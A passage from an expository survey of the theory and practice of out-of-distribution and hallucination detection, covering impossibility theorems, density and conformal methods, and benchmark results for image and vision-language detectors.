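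Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists for a collection of candidate sets exactly when a learner could identify the sets in Gold's sense. One half of the proof is straightforward, because a learner that eventually identifies K can check more and more of the model's outputs against K and will reach a false one if there is any.

The other half builds a learner out of a detector. The learner goes through the candidate sets in order and discards any that lack a statement it has received. True statements cannot refute candidates that are too large, so the learner hands each remaining candidate to the detector as if it were a model's output. The detector eventually flags any candidate that is too large, because it contains falsehoods. After enough steps, K is the first candidate to pass both tests. Detecting hallucinations from true statements alone is therefore no easier than identifying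 the truth, and Angluin's condition rules out most collections.

One example in the paper by Karbasi and colleagues seems to be wrong, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. They state that no detector exists for the collection consisting of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But the smallest number in each set identifies it. If the set is the multiples of 6, for instance, the number 6 eventually appears and nothing smaller ever does.

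Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable collection, meaning every collection whose sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose the detector eventually receives every possible statement, each correctly labelled "true" or "false". It only has to check whether the model can output any of the statements labelled false so far. Once it finds one, it reports a hallucination, and that verdict is final. Until then, it reports none.

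Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training language models with human feedback. The support is limited because their theorem assumes that every falsehood eventually appears with a label, after an unknown wait. The theorem doesn't establish how much 5,000 labelled errors would help with a new kind of error, and they leave open how many labelled errors are needed. The negative result has a firmer basis, since it holds even with perfectly clean data, unlimited computing power and a sharp line between true and false, but it does require an infinite collection. In a finite collection, every set has a tell-tale, which contains, for each smaller set inside it, one member that the smaller set lacks.

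Producing new members of an unknown set is much easier than finding its border. Karbasi and colleagues contrast their result with Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan's theorem that, for any countable collection of infinite sets, a learner can always eventually produce new members of the unknown set. For example, suppose one candidate set contains all whole numbers, including negative ones, and each of the others contains all whole numbers from some lower limit upwards. A learner can always produce a new member by adding one to the largest number it has seen. But it can't reliably determine whether the set has a lower limit, because the smallest number it has seen may or may not be that limit.

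### Learning from a finite sample

Real detectors receive a limited number of examples and may make a few mistakes. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study what a learner can guarantee under these conditions. In their framework a scenario consists of a distribution of members, a distribution of outsiders, and the proportion α of outsiders among the cases that arrive in use. The learner receives n labelled members and no outsiders. It then chooses a rule h from a hypothesis class, the set of rules available to it. The risk of the rule is

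R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

If every mistake counts equally, R_in is the share of members that the rule rejects or puts in the wrong class, and R_out is the share of outsiders that it accepts. OOD detection is learnable for a collection of scenarios if some training procedure has, in every scenario, an expected risk within ε(n) of the lowest risk that any rule in the class can achieve. The bound ε(n) must be the same for every scenario and shrink to zero as n grows.

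Since the learner doesn't know α, this is possible only if the lowest achievable risk splits into two parts for every value of α:

min R = (1 − α) · min R_in + α · min R_out

A single rule must therefore do as well as possible on members and on outsiders at the same time, or come arbitrarily close. If the two goals conflict, the best compromise depends on α, and the training data contain no information about α.

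For example, suppose 20 per cent of the zebra photographs and all the photographs of outsiders are dark blurs. A rule that rejects blurs wrongly rejects 20 per cent of the members but accepts no outsiders. A rule that accepts blurs keeps every member but also accepts every outsider. If outsiders make up 1 per cent of cases, rejecting blurs gives a risk of about 0.2 and accepting them gives 0.01. If outsiders make up half of cases, the risks are 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. The training photographs are the same in both scenarios, so no learner can choose the better rule in both.

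Members and outsiders overlap in this way in some scenarios, so Fang and colleagues conclude that OOD detection isn't learnable over all possible scenarios whenever the hypothesis class offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting.

Fang and colleagues prove another impossibility theorem that holds even without overlap. It covers the collection of all scenarios in which members and outsiders never coincide, and it concerns hypothesis classes of limited flexibility. Learning theorists measure flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the rules in a class can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Rules of the form "accept everything between a and b" have VC dimension 2, because they can divide two points on a line in all four ways but can't accept the outer two of three points while rejecting the middle one.

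In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees that enough examples will lead to a nearly optimal rule, whatever the distribution. The usual networks have a finite VC dimension, which is part of the reason learning from examples has a theoretical foundation. But a finite VC dimension doesn't make OOD detection learnable. The theorem applies whenever the class contains, for any given point, a rule that rejects it, and there is no finite limit on how many points a single rule in the class can accept.

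### Changing the threshold doesn't help

Many experiments measure how well a detector ranks its inputs, without fixing a threshold. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score for membership than a randomly chosen outsider, with ties counting half. The AUC doesn't depend on α, so it avoids the conflict in the example with the blurs, but Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility theorems for it.

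The conflict is now between different kinds of outsider. Suppose the members are of ten equally common kinds, and every outsider looks exactly like kind 1. The best ranking puts kind 1 at the bottom and has an AUC of 0.95, because nine members in ten rank above the outsider and the tenth ties with it. If every outsider looks like kind 2 instead, the best ranking puts kind 2 at the bottom. A ranking with kind 1 at the bottom and kind 2 just above it scores 0.95 if the outsiders look like kind 1, but 0.85 if they look like kind 2. Tying the two kinds at the bottom gives 0.90 in both cases. No learner can guarantee 0.95, because it can't tell from the training data which outsiders will come.

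### When detection becomes learnable

Fang and colleagues also describe several situations in which detection is learnable. If there are finitely many possible distributions of members and the inputs lie in a bounded space, detection is learnable exactly when a condition they call compatibility holds. For each distribution of members, a single rule must be nearly optimal both for those members and for every outsider distribution that might accompany them. This means that the correct verdicts must not conflict between scenarios that produce the same training data.

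Another route requires finitely many possible inputs and a network large enough to represent nearly every rule. Digital photographs technically meet the first requirement, since a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 whole numbers between 0 and 255. But the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any collection of photographs that people could assemble.

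A third result assumes that members and outsiders together fill the whole space of inputs, with no part too thinly populated. Finding no training examples in a region is then evidence that the region isn't wholly inside the border. Suppose members and outsiders don't overlap, and the space has a total volume of 1. If an equal mixture of the two has a density of at least 0.25 everywhere, then members have a density of at least 0.5 wherever they occur. A region with 1 per cent of the volume that belongs entirely to members therefore contains at least 0.5 per cent of them. The chance that 2,000 training examples all miss it is at most 0.995²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

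Fang and colleagues also require the hypothesis class to contain a perfect rule for each scenario and to have limited flexibility. But their proof relies most on the assumption that outsiders occupy the space that members leave free. The training examples provide no evidence for this assumption.

### A guarantee without a fixed number of examples

These theorems use a demanding definition of learnability, because one schedule ε(n) must cover every scenario. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this uniform learnability. One can state in advance how many examples will be enough for a given accuracy and confidence, whichever scenario is true. They compare it with non-uniform learnability, in which the learner still always stops with a good enough rule, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the scenario and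 has no upper limit across scenarios.

The weaker requirement doesn't help if the only assumption is that members and outsiders never coincide. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this using a gap too small for the learner to notice. In one world, members are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and outsiders lie elsewhere. In another, members avoid a tiny gap in the interval, and all the outsiders sit at a single point y inside that gap. If the gap is a millionth of the interval, 10,000 examples from the first world have at least a 99 per cent chance of missing it. When they do, the learner gets the same data in both worlds.

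Suppose the learner accepts a typical point of the interval with probability p. In the world without a gap, it rejects a share 1 − p of the members, so its risk is at least (1 − α)(1 − p). In the world with a gap, the outsiders may sit at a point the learner accepts with probability p or more, so its risk is about αp or higher. The larger of these two bounds is smallest when they are equal, which happens at p = 1 − α. Both then equal α(1 − α), so no learner can guarantee an expected risk below this in every scenario. If outsiders make up 10 per cent of cases (α = 0.1), the limit is 0.09, while a rule that accepts everything has a risk of 0.10.

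The same construction disproves a conjecture from the 2022 conference version of Fang and colleagues' paper. They had suggested that OOD detection would be learnable if the hypothesis class was learnable in ordinary classification and contained a rule nearly optimal for both members and outsiders in each scenario. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample uses rules that accept the whole interval except for one point, a class with a VC dimension of only 1.

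Detection becomes non-uniformly learnable if we know a distance τ such that every non-member is more than τ away from every member. The learner then accepts only what lies within τ of a training example. It never accepts a non-member, but it rejects members that are not yet close to any example. A few dozen examples will probably reach all the members if they form ten tight clusters of equal size, but a million such clusters would take millions of examples. No number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every scenario, but the learner can keep testing its rule on fresh members and stop collecting examples once the rule rejects few enough of those members.

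If one also knows how widely the members are spread, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof divides the space into small cubes and calculates how many examples are needed for at least one to fall in every cube that contains a non-negligible share of the members. With inputs of two numbers each, a spread of ten times τ and a tolerated risk of 5 per cent, there are fewer than 800 cubes, and about 155,000 examples are enough to succeed with 95 per cent probability. With inputs of ten numbers each, the bound on the number of cubes rises to about 10¹⁸. A photograph consists of many thousands of numbers, so the guarantee has no practical use for photographs unless they are first reduced to far fewer numbers.

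Garov and Chaudhuri consider several other assumptions. In the table, "smooth density" means that the density of members, or of outsiders, can't change faster than some known rate. "Convex" means that the straight line between any two points in the members' region stays inside it.

| What one assumes | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Members and outsiders never coincide | no | no |
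| They are more than a known distance apart | yes | yes, if members have a known maximum spread |
| They never coincide, and there is a smooth density | yes | yes, if members have a known maximum spread |
| They never coincide, and the members' region is convex (two or more dimensions) | no | no |
| As in the row above, and members have a density | yes | no, even with a known maximum spread |

Convexity lets the learner safely accept everything between its training examples, but the learner may still reject almost every new member. Suppose nearly all members lie exactly on the edge of a circular disc. Joining any finite number of them gives a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so almost every new member falls outside it. Requiring members to have a density excludes this case, because the edge has no area and a member would therefore have zero probability of lying on it.

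These positive results depend on knowledge about distances or densities that a learner cannot check if it sees only members. If a plush zebra lies closer to the training photographs than a real zebra in an unusual pose does, no suitable τ exists. Fang and colleagues call the theory of such close outsiders an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may work as well as they do because real data are easier than the worst case the theorems cover, but they admit that their own results generally fall short of explaining that success.

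### Density is not a test of membership

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that rejecting inputs that are rare among members can fail to detect outsiders, even if the density (how common each kind of input is among members) is exactly right. Researchers had already noticed that models built to estimate such densities often fail to flag pictures from other collections, but many attributed this to poor estimates.

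A density is a probability per unit of length, so it depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a quantity x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. At x = 0.2 the density is 0.4, and at x = 0.9 it is 1.8, so 0.2 looks like the more suspicious value. Now somebody records u = x⁴ instead. No information is lost, because x is the fourth root of u. To find the density on the new scale, divide the old density by the rate at which u changes with x, which is 4x³:

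- at x = 0.2, the density is 0.4 / 0.032 = 12.5
- at x = 0.9, the density is 1.8 / 2.916 ≈ 0.62

The order has reversed, so 0.9 now looks more suspicious. The fourth power squeezes small values together, so the same probability occupies a much shorter stretch of the scale there. On the scale x², the density is exactly 1 everywhere.

A detector that rejects the 5 per cent of members with the lowest density would reject x below about 0.22 if density is measured on the original scale, and x above about 0.97 if it is measured on the scale x⁴. Each version accepts 95 per cent of the members and everything the other rejects. Infinitely many other regions also contain 95 per cent of the members, and the density alone gives no reason to prefer one to another.

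Le Lan and Dinh show that under weak assumptions any continuous distribution, in any number of dimensions, has a reversible change of scale that makes its density the same everywhere. They also show how to build changes of scale that give each point almost any chosen density. Some detectors instead accept an input if its log density is close to the average log density of members, because in many dimensions the densest point can be quite untypical. With 10,000 independent numbers from a standard bell curve, the density is highest where all of them are zero, yet nearly every draw lies about 100 units from that point. But this test also fails when the density is the same everywhere, because it then accepts every input.

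The argument relies on a principle that Le Lan and Dinh state explicitly: with unlimited data and computing power, whether something counts as an anomaly should not depend on a reversible change in how one records it. One could reject this principle and hold that some scales are better than others. For instance, pixel values may reflect something about how people see. Le Lan and Dinh don't deny that the choice of scale can reflect useful knowledge, but they object that people who build density-based detectors rarely justify their choice, even though it affects which inputs the detectors flag as anomalies.

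The ratio of the members' density to the outsiders' density does not depend on the scale. Suppose outsiders are spread evenly over x, with a density of 1. The ratio is then 0.4 at x = 0.2 and 1.8 at x = 0.9. On the scale x⁴, the outsiders' densities at these points become 31.25 and about 0.34, but the ratios stay the same because the change of scale divides both densities by the same factor at each point. However, using this ratio requires someone to specify how the outsiders are distributed.

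### A guarantee for members only

Statistics does offer one guarantee that requires no knowledge of outsiders, no assumption about densities and not even a good detector. It uses what statisticians call a conformal p-value. Take any procedure that gives each input a score, with higher scores for stranger inputs. Set aside 99 members that played no part in building the procedure, and score them. For a new input, count how many of these 99 calibration examples score at least as high, and compute

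p = (1 + that count) / 100

At a 5 per cent level, the detector rejects the input if p is 0.05 or less, which means that at most four calibration examples score as high as the input. For instance, it rejects the input if two of them do (p = 0.03) and accepts it if 30 do (p = 0.31).

If the new input is a member from the same distribution as the other 99, and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. The detector rejects it only if its score is among the top five, so the chance of rejection is 5 in 100. Ties can only lower that chance. This result holds however the scores are produced, whether by a large neural network or a random number generator.

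The guarantee also doesn't limit how many outsiders the detector accepts. If the scores are random numbers, the detector rejects 5 per cent of outsiders and accepts 95 per cent. A careful procedure might reject every sofa but accept every plush zebra. If outsiders tend to get lower scores than members, as they can when the score is based on density, the detector may accept all of them. In all these cases it still rejects 5 per cent of members.

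A rejection therefore isn't strong evidence that an input is an outsider. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures show outsiders and the detector catches all 10. It also rejects about 50 of the 990 members, so only about one rejection in six is correct. If it catches only 5 of the 10, about one rejection in eleven is correct.

The 5 per cent is an average over many possible sets of calibration examples. With one particular set of 99, the true share of members rejected typically falls between 3 and 7 per cent, and more calibration examples narrow this range. Like a test error, the 5 per cent is also an average over members, and it holds only while their distribution stays the same. If 4 per cent of the reserve's zebra photographs come from night cameras, the detector could reject all of them and still meet the 5 per cent guarantee.

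The same counting argument can limit the share of outsiders that a detector accepts, but it requires a sample of outsiders. With 99 photographs of plush zebras, one can set a threshold that accepts at most 5 per cent of plush zebras on average, though it may reject many real zebras. This limit holds only for plush zebras from the same source as the sample.

### Extra knowledge and its source

All these results assume that the training examples really are members, an assumption that mislabelled pictures of plush toys would violate. In the impossibility theorems, a detector also succeeds only if it works in every world the theorem allows. A detector that fails in one of those worlds may still work well in the actual one, although the training data won't show whether it does.

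The impossibility results no longer hold if the learner has either of two kinds of extra knowledge. The first is knowledge of non-members, such as Karbasi and colleagues' labelled errors, a density for non-members, or a calibration sample of them. The second is a restriction on the possible boundaries between members and non-members, such as Angluin's tell-tales or a minimum distance between the two groups.

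In the toy case with four yes-or-no features (striped, horse-like, alive, wild), the examples left ten of the sixteen combinations undecided, so 1,024 borders fitted them. Each label for an undecided combination halves that number, so labelling all ten leaves a single border. Labelling every undecided combination is manageable when there are only sixteen combinations in total, but not when they include all the photographs that a camera could take.

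Suppose instead that someone knows the border has the form "everything that has all of these features", but not which features belong on the list. There are only 16 such borders. The learner can start by accepting only animals that have all four features, and drop a feature whenever a member lacks it. As long as the assumption is true, this learner never accepts an outsider, even with no examples of outsiders, because each acceptance follows by deduction from the assumption and the examples. With ordinary zebras as examples, it rejects the plush zebra, which isn't alive, and the brown horse, which has no stripes. Garov and Chaudhuri use a general form of this idea, accepting only inputs that every scenario consistent with the data would allow.

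Then a zebra foal is born without stripes. The reserve labels it a member, the learner drops "striped" from its list, and from then on it accepts every wild horse. The assumption is wrong, because the foal and a wild horse match on all four recorded features, so no border could include one and exclude the other. Someone would have to add a fifth feature to separate them, and the four recorded features don't indicate which one.

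## What do image classifiers do with examples from outside?

The impossibility theorems establish that every detector fails in some possible world, but only experiments can show how well detectors do on real photographs. The results depend heavily on the kind of outside example. The simplest detector flags pictures for which the network's confidence, meaning its largest softmax value, is low. In a large family of networks, however, confidence rises very far from the training examples, so this detector can miss pictures that are very unlike them.

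### Why confidence can grow with distance

Many image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once we know which units output zero for a given picture, the rest of the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so each raw score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant (an affine function). A picture that switches other units to zero gets a different formula, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own affine formulas.

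Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that these networks can become almost certain about inputs far from anything they were trained on. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many convex regions, and within each region its raw scores change at a constant rate along any straight line. Multiplying all of a picture's pixel values by larger and larger numbers moves it outwards along such a line. The line can't re-enter a convex region it has left, and there are finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one. Unless two classes tie for the fastest rate there, the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 100 per cent.

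With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the raw scores:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(–gap))

Suppose the gap between the raw scores for "zebra" and "horse" grows by 0.5 with every unit of distance. At distance 2 the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73 per cent. At distance 20 the gap is 10 and the confidence is over 99.99 per cent. If we divide every raw score by 10 to make the network more cautious, it still reaches this confidence, but at distance 200.

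Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a photograph can't be scaled up without limit and the theorem doesn't directly apply. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9 per cent confident of some class, then forced the values back into the permitted range. For networks trained on four different image collections, confidence stayed above 95 per cent on between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of the resulting images.

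This behaviour comes from the network's design and isn't an inevitable result of learning from examples. In a radial basis function network, each raw score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so all the scores are close to zero far from the examples, and softmax gives each of K classes a confidence of about 1/K. Many newer image networks, including transformers, contain operations that are not affine, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

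### How detectors score a picture

Researchers usually set a detector's threshold so that it accepts 95 per cent of members, then report the share of outsiders it also accepts, called FPR95 (lower is better). Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as dogs, horses and trucks. The network's average confidence was 95 per cent on new pictures from CIFAR-10 and 80 per cent on photographs of house numbers. The confidence scores for the two groups still overlapped so much that a detector based on them had an FPR95 of 78 per cent.

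Other detectors use the raw scores before softmax, because these keep the overall level that softmax discards. In the earlier example, softmax gave the same confidence for raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 as for –6, –8 and –9. A detector based on the largest raw score would use 4 in the first case and –6 in the second. Another popular score, called energy, combines all the raw scores as log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which gives 4.17 and –5.83.

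A second family measures distance, though usually not between the pixels of two pictures. It uses features, the numbers that the network computes in its last layer before the raw scores. The common Mahalanobis method works as follows:

1. Run the training pictures through the network and record their features.
2. Average the features for each class, and measure how widely pictures scatter around these averages in each direction.
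3. For a new picture, compute the distance to the nearest class average, measuring each deviation relative to the usual scatter in that direction.
4. Flag the picture if the distance passes the threshold.

A deviation of 2 counts as 2 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but as 20 where it is 0.1. Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023) describe several related methods in *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification*. One records the range of values each unit takes on the training pictures, then counts how many units fall outside their range on a new picture. Their own detector learns recurring parts of each class, so it can support a rejection with evidence, for instance that a supposed bird has no visible wings, tail or beak.

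A third approach trains a generative model to estimate, without labels, how likely each picture is, and treats pictures of low likelihood as outsiders. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that such a model can assign higher likelihood to outsiders than to pictures from its own domain. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 pictures needed 3.464 bits on average, while the house numbers, which were not in its training data, needed only 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the house numbers needed about 3,300 fewer bits per picture, and each bit fewer doubles the likelihood.

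Two other kinds of generative model showed the same reversal, as did models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues explained the effect in a simplified version of Glow by how much the pixel values vary in each collection. Le Lan and Dinh later used their density argument to show that even a perfect estimate of likelihood would not solve the problem.

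The remaining family of methods trains the classifier on sample outsiders. In one version, the designer adds noise pictures to the training set and penalises the network for confidence on them. Hein and colleagues found that this lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise from 83 to 10 per cent, the lowest possible with ten classes. But when they searched for small changes to the noise that would raise the confidence, it rose to 98 per cent. They then built this search into the training, which lowered this figure to 11 per cent. Confidence on house numbers also fell, from 80 to 26 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a collection of similar pictures in other classes, it stayed at 76 per cent, so training on noise helped very little with outsiders that resemble the network's own classes.

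### What uncertainty and distance measure

The first two families share the mismatch that Li and colleagues describe, because having an uncertain label or unusual features is not the same as coming from outside the domain. Li and colleagues constructed cases that show the difference.

In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis method had an AUC of 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks, so no threshold on its confidence could separate them.

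Li and colleagues found similar failures in networks trained on many more classes, the full 1,000 in ImageNet. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Networks assign low confidence to these images, and confidence-based detectors separated them from images that belong to no class with an AUC of only about 0.6. Networks also assigned as much confidence to close-ups of striped textures, which belong to no class, as to ordinary ImageNet pictures.

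Across 14 networks and three collections of outsiders, the confidence detector accepted an average of 66.5 per cent of outsiders when set to accept 95 per cent of members, a measure called FPR95. Detectors based on the networks' raw scores or on the spread of the softmax numbers also had an average FPR95 of over 60 per cent.

Li and colleagues also tried to find out how much of the failure of feature scores comes from the features and how much from the distance formula. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both members and outsiders, which gave it information that no real detector has. Even this classifier made errors on difficult outsiders, and they call these errors irreducible. The word is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate what a linear one cannot, and another network might compute better features from the same picture.

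The distance formula was also at fault, because most directions in feature space don't help to tell a given set of outsiders from members and add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for the outsiders in the test, the AUC of the Mahalanobis method rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that helped with one collection of outsiders made the detector worse on others, so a designer would have to know which outsiders to expect before choosing which directions to keep.

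In one of their experiments, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 96.3 per cent on its own test data, but a detector based on its uncertainty failed to flag at least 95 per cent of sentence pairs taken from image captions. These pairs come from a different distribution, but it is doubtful whether a detector should flag them, since judging whether one caption follows from another seems well within the system's purpose.

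### What the repairs mended

Combining confidence and feature distance would help if they failed on different pictures. Li and colleagues added the two scores and found an improvement for some networks on textures, but no clear advantage on photographs of plants and animals or on new ImageNet-like classes. ViM, a more sophisticated combination, was no more consistent. Where examples from outside have the same features as examples from inside, the raw scores computed from those features can't separate them.

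Outlier exposure, which trains a network on sample images from outside its classes, improved the detection of new classes in most tests. It did not improve the detection of handwritten digits, which look unlike both the network's own classes and the sample images. It also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered pictures of its own classes.

Li and colleagues tested the extra "none of these" class on a network that classifies keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of outsiders. The network then recognised bottles and cans as outsiders, because they resemble cups. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines.

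Another proposal is to measure uncertainty about the network's weights, for example by training several networks and seeing where their predictions differ. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited examples of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks it would vanish, even though the network could still be given images of other things. In an experiment with these three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection of outside images got worse as they added training data.

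Larger networks trained on more data did better. On pictures of new ImageNet-like classes, the FPR95 of the confidence detector was 83 per cent for a small network, ResNet-18, and 56 per cent for the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on an internet-scale collection. Using the largest raw score instead of confidence lowered DINOv2's figure to 45 per cent. Even with DINOv2's features, the linear classifier that had seen the outsiders had an AUC below 0.95. Some of the best results came from networks whose earlier training had included the collection from which the test outsiders came, so these pictures were not really new to them.

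Newer generative models have not solved the problems with the likelihood approach. Li and colleagues tried a diffusion transformer, which produces realistic pictures by removing noise step by step. After training on ImageNet, it detected plants and animals from another collection as outside its training data reasonably well, but it failed on textures, which it could often restore from noisy versions despite never having trained on them.

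They also show that a better model of the members can make a worse detector. Suppose members follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outsiders one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that has learnt the members' curve perfectly gives –2 and 2 the same likelihood, although 2 is far more likely to be an outsider. Its AUC is 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the members badly, but it gives smaller numbers higher likelihoods than larger ones, and its AUC is 0.92. The perfect model does worse because it contains no information about where the outsiders are.

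### Detectors that know more words

The strongest recent results come from vision-language models such as CLIP, which turn pictures and written descriptions into lists of numbers and measure how similar those lists are. The basic detector, MCM, compares a picture with the name of each member class and applies softmax to the similarities. It has the usual weakness of softmax because it compares the picture only with those names.

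A later detector, NegLabel, adds thousands of names of non-members from the dictionary database WordNet. Suppose a picture of a zebra-print sofa has a similarity of 0.28 to "zebra", 0.20 to "horse" and 0.30 to "sofa". NegLabel divides the similarities by 0.01 before applying softmax. If the list held only "zebra" and "horse", "zebra" would get more than 99.9 per cent of the probability. With "sofa" added, the two member names together get only 12 per cent, so the detector can reject the picture.

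*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that also learns while it is in use. When NegLabel classifies an incoming picture as a member or an outsider with very high confidence, the method uses that picture to adjust its record of what members or outsiders look like. The paper compares the three detectors on standard tests, which separate "near" outsiders, which look similar to members, from "far" ones, which look clearly different. The table gives the FPR95 in per cent.

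| Members | Outsiders | MCM | NegLabel | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 31 | 29 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 75 | 71 | 46 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 59 | 41 | 22 |
| ImageNet | near | 79 | 69 | 53 |
| ImageNet | far | 69 | 24 | 13 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that a network can't identify outsiders at all. With ImageNet as the domain, the best detector rejects 87 per cent of far outsiders while keeping 95 per cent of members, without anyone having to check each verdict. It does much worse on near outsiders, accepting more than half of them. The near tests for ImageNet include NINCO, the collection that people checked by hand, so the misses can't all be members mislabelled as outsiders.

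The improvement also depends on knowledge of non-members, one of the two kinds of extra knowledge that the theorems require. NegLabel gets this knowledge from a dictionary, and the method of Hu and colleagues gets more from the outsiders it encounters. That method would have little to learn from in a reserve where an outsider appears once a month. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes a detector that uses two other AI models, GPT-4 and LLaVA, to propose names for possible outsiders. CLIP learned from a vast collection of captioned pictures from the web, which must have included many pictures of sofas.

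NegLabel's list of names has gaps, however, because the method chooses words whose meanings are unlike those of all the member classes. This works for sofas, but it tends to leave out phrases such as "plush zebra", which are close in meaning to a member class.

### Do the tests resemble deployment?

A benchmark result depends on the detector, the set of members and the set of outsiders. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) varied the members by testing seven detectors on seventeen collections, including birds, food, satellite images and line drawings. Every detector had an FPR95 of at least 89 per cent on at least one collection. In a separate comparison of three vision-language models, changing only the model changed which detector performed best in 7 of 13 cases.

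De la Jara and colleagues attribute many of these reversals to the difference between how well a picture matches its best class name (level) and how far that name stands out from the others (sharpness). MCM discards the level. When the members were bird species, its FPR95 was 23 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the largest raw score. With ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, sharpness worked better. On satellite images and line drawings, where even members don't match any name sharply, MCM did little better than chance.

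NegLabel's dictionary didn't transfer well either. Compared with MCM, it lowered the FPR95 by 13 points on ImageNet but raised it by 7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 38 on handwritten digits. The words it chose in each case overlapped by about 90 per cent. De la Jara and colleagues propose computing a detector's own score, the level and the sharpness, comparing each with its usual values for members, and judging the picture by the worst of the three. This reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 43 to 31 per cent without any examples of outsiders.

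The choice of outsiders can also distort test results. Most come from other public collections, and De la Jara and colleagues found a picture in one of these that duplicated an ImageNet picture. Such duplicates make detectors look worse than they are. Other features of the tests make them look better. For example, the near test in *Vision Also You Need* uses 10 ImageNet classes as members and 20 similar ones as outsiders, or the other way round, so both groups come from the same tidy source. Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that no collection can represent all possible outsiders, and that the labels "near" and "far" are used without a measure of distance. They propose a supplementary test in which the examiner blurs, rotates, brightens or adds noise to member pictures by increasing amounts, and checks whether the detector's confidence falls steadily. A detector that passes this test responds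 to distortion, but a slightly blurred picture of a zebra should still count as a member.

*SatoyamaCT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem close to the game reserve's, monitoring deer, boar and other animals that damage crops. It uses 12,642 pictures of animals from automatic cameras in three rural regions of Japan, about three quarters of them taken at night in infrared. Ecologists verified every label. Detectors of species that the classifier hadn't been trained on had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.96 overall, which is high given that those species were all wild animals too. A separate program had already found the animals and cut them out of the pictures, so the test doesn't cover objects such as deckchairs.

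Both the classifiers and the detectors meant to safeguard them did worse in Wakayama, a region new to them, even though deer there are as much in the domain as deer anywhere else. The classifiers' accuracy was 16 to 27 percentage points lower. Four different networks and several training methods designed for changes of location failed to close this gap.

When the system abstained on the half of the Wakayama pictures about which it was least confident, its accuracy rose from 59 per cent on all the pictures to 82 per cent on those it answered. It must therefore have been right on only about 37 per cent of the other half, so its confidence was a useful guide to its mistakes. An ecologist would still have to examine half the pictures, and nearly one in five of the system's answers on the rest would be wrong.

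## Can language models deduce, and can they tell what they do not know?

An image classifier can only give a label or decline to give one, but a language model can write out premises, steps and a conclusion, and can also write that it doesn't know. Both abilities bear on a 2022 critique by Holmberg, who called neural networks "void of understanding and reasoning capabilities" and argued that a network without a theory can neither give a scientifically valid explanation nor recognise data from outside its domain. His case study used photographs, but he lists text among the raw inputs such networks learn from, so his claims extend to language models.

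### A network that imitates a logician

Some networks could approximate deduction before Holmberg's paper. In *Ontology Reasoning with Deep Neural Networks*, Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz (2018) trained networks to draw the conclusions that follow from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of thing in a domain, their properties and their possible relations. In one example, the rules are that only objects can be held, no object is human, and an object is wherever its holder is. If Mary is in the kitchen holding an apple, it follows that the apple is in the kitchen and isn't human.

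A conventional reasoning program reaches these conclusions by applying the rules one at a time. The network never applies a rule explicitly. It works like this:

1. It assigns every individual (Mary, the apple, the kitchen) a random list of numbers.
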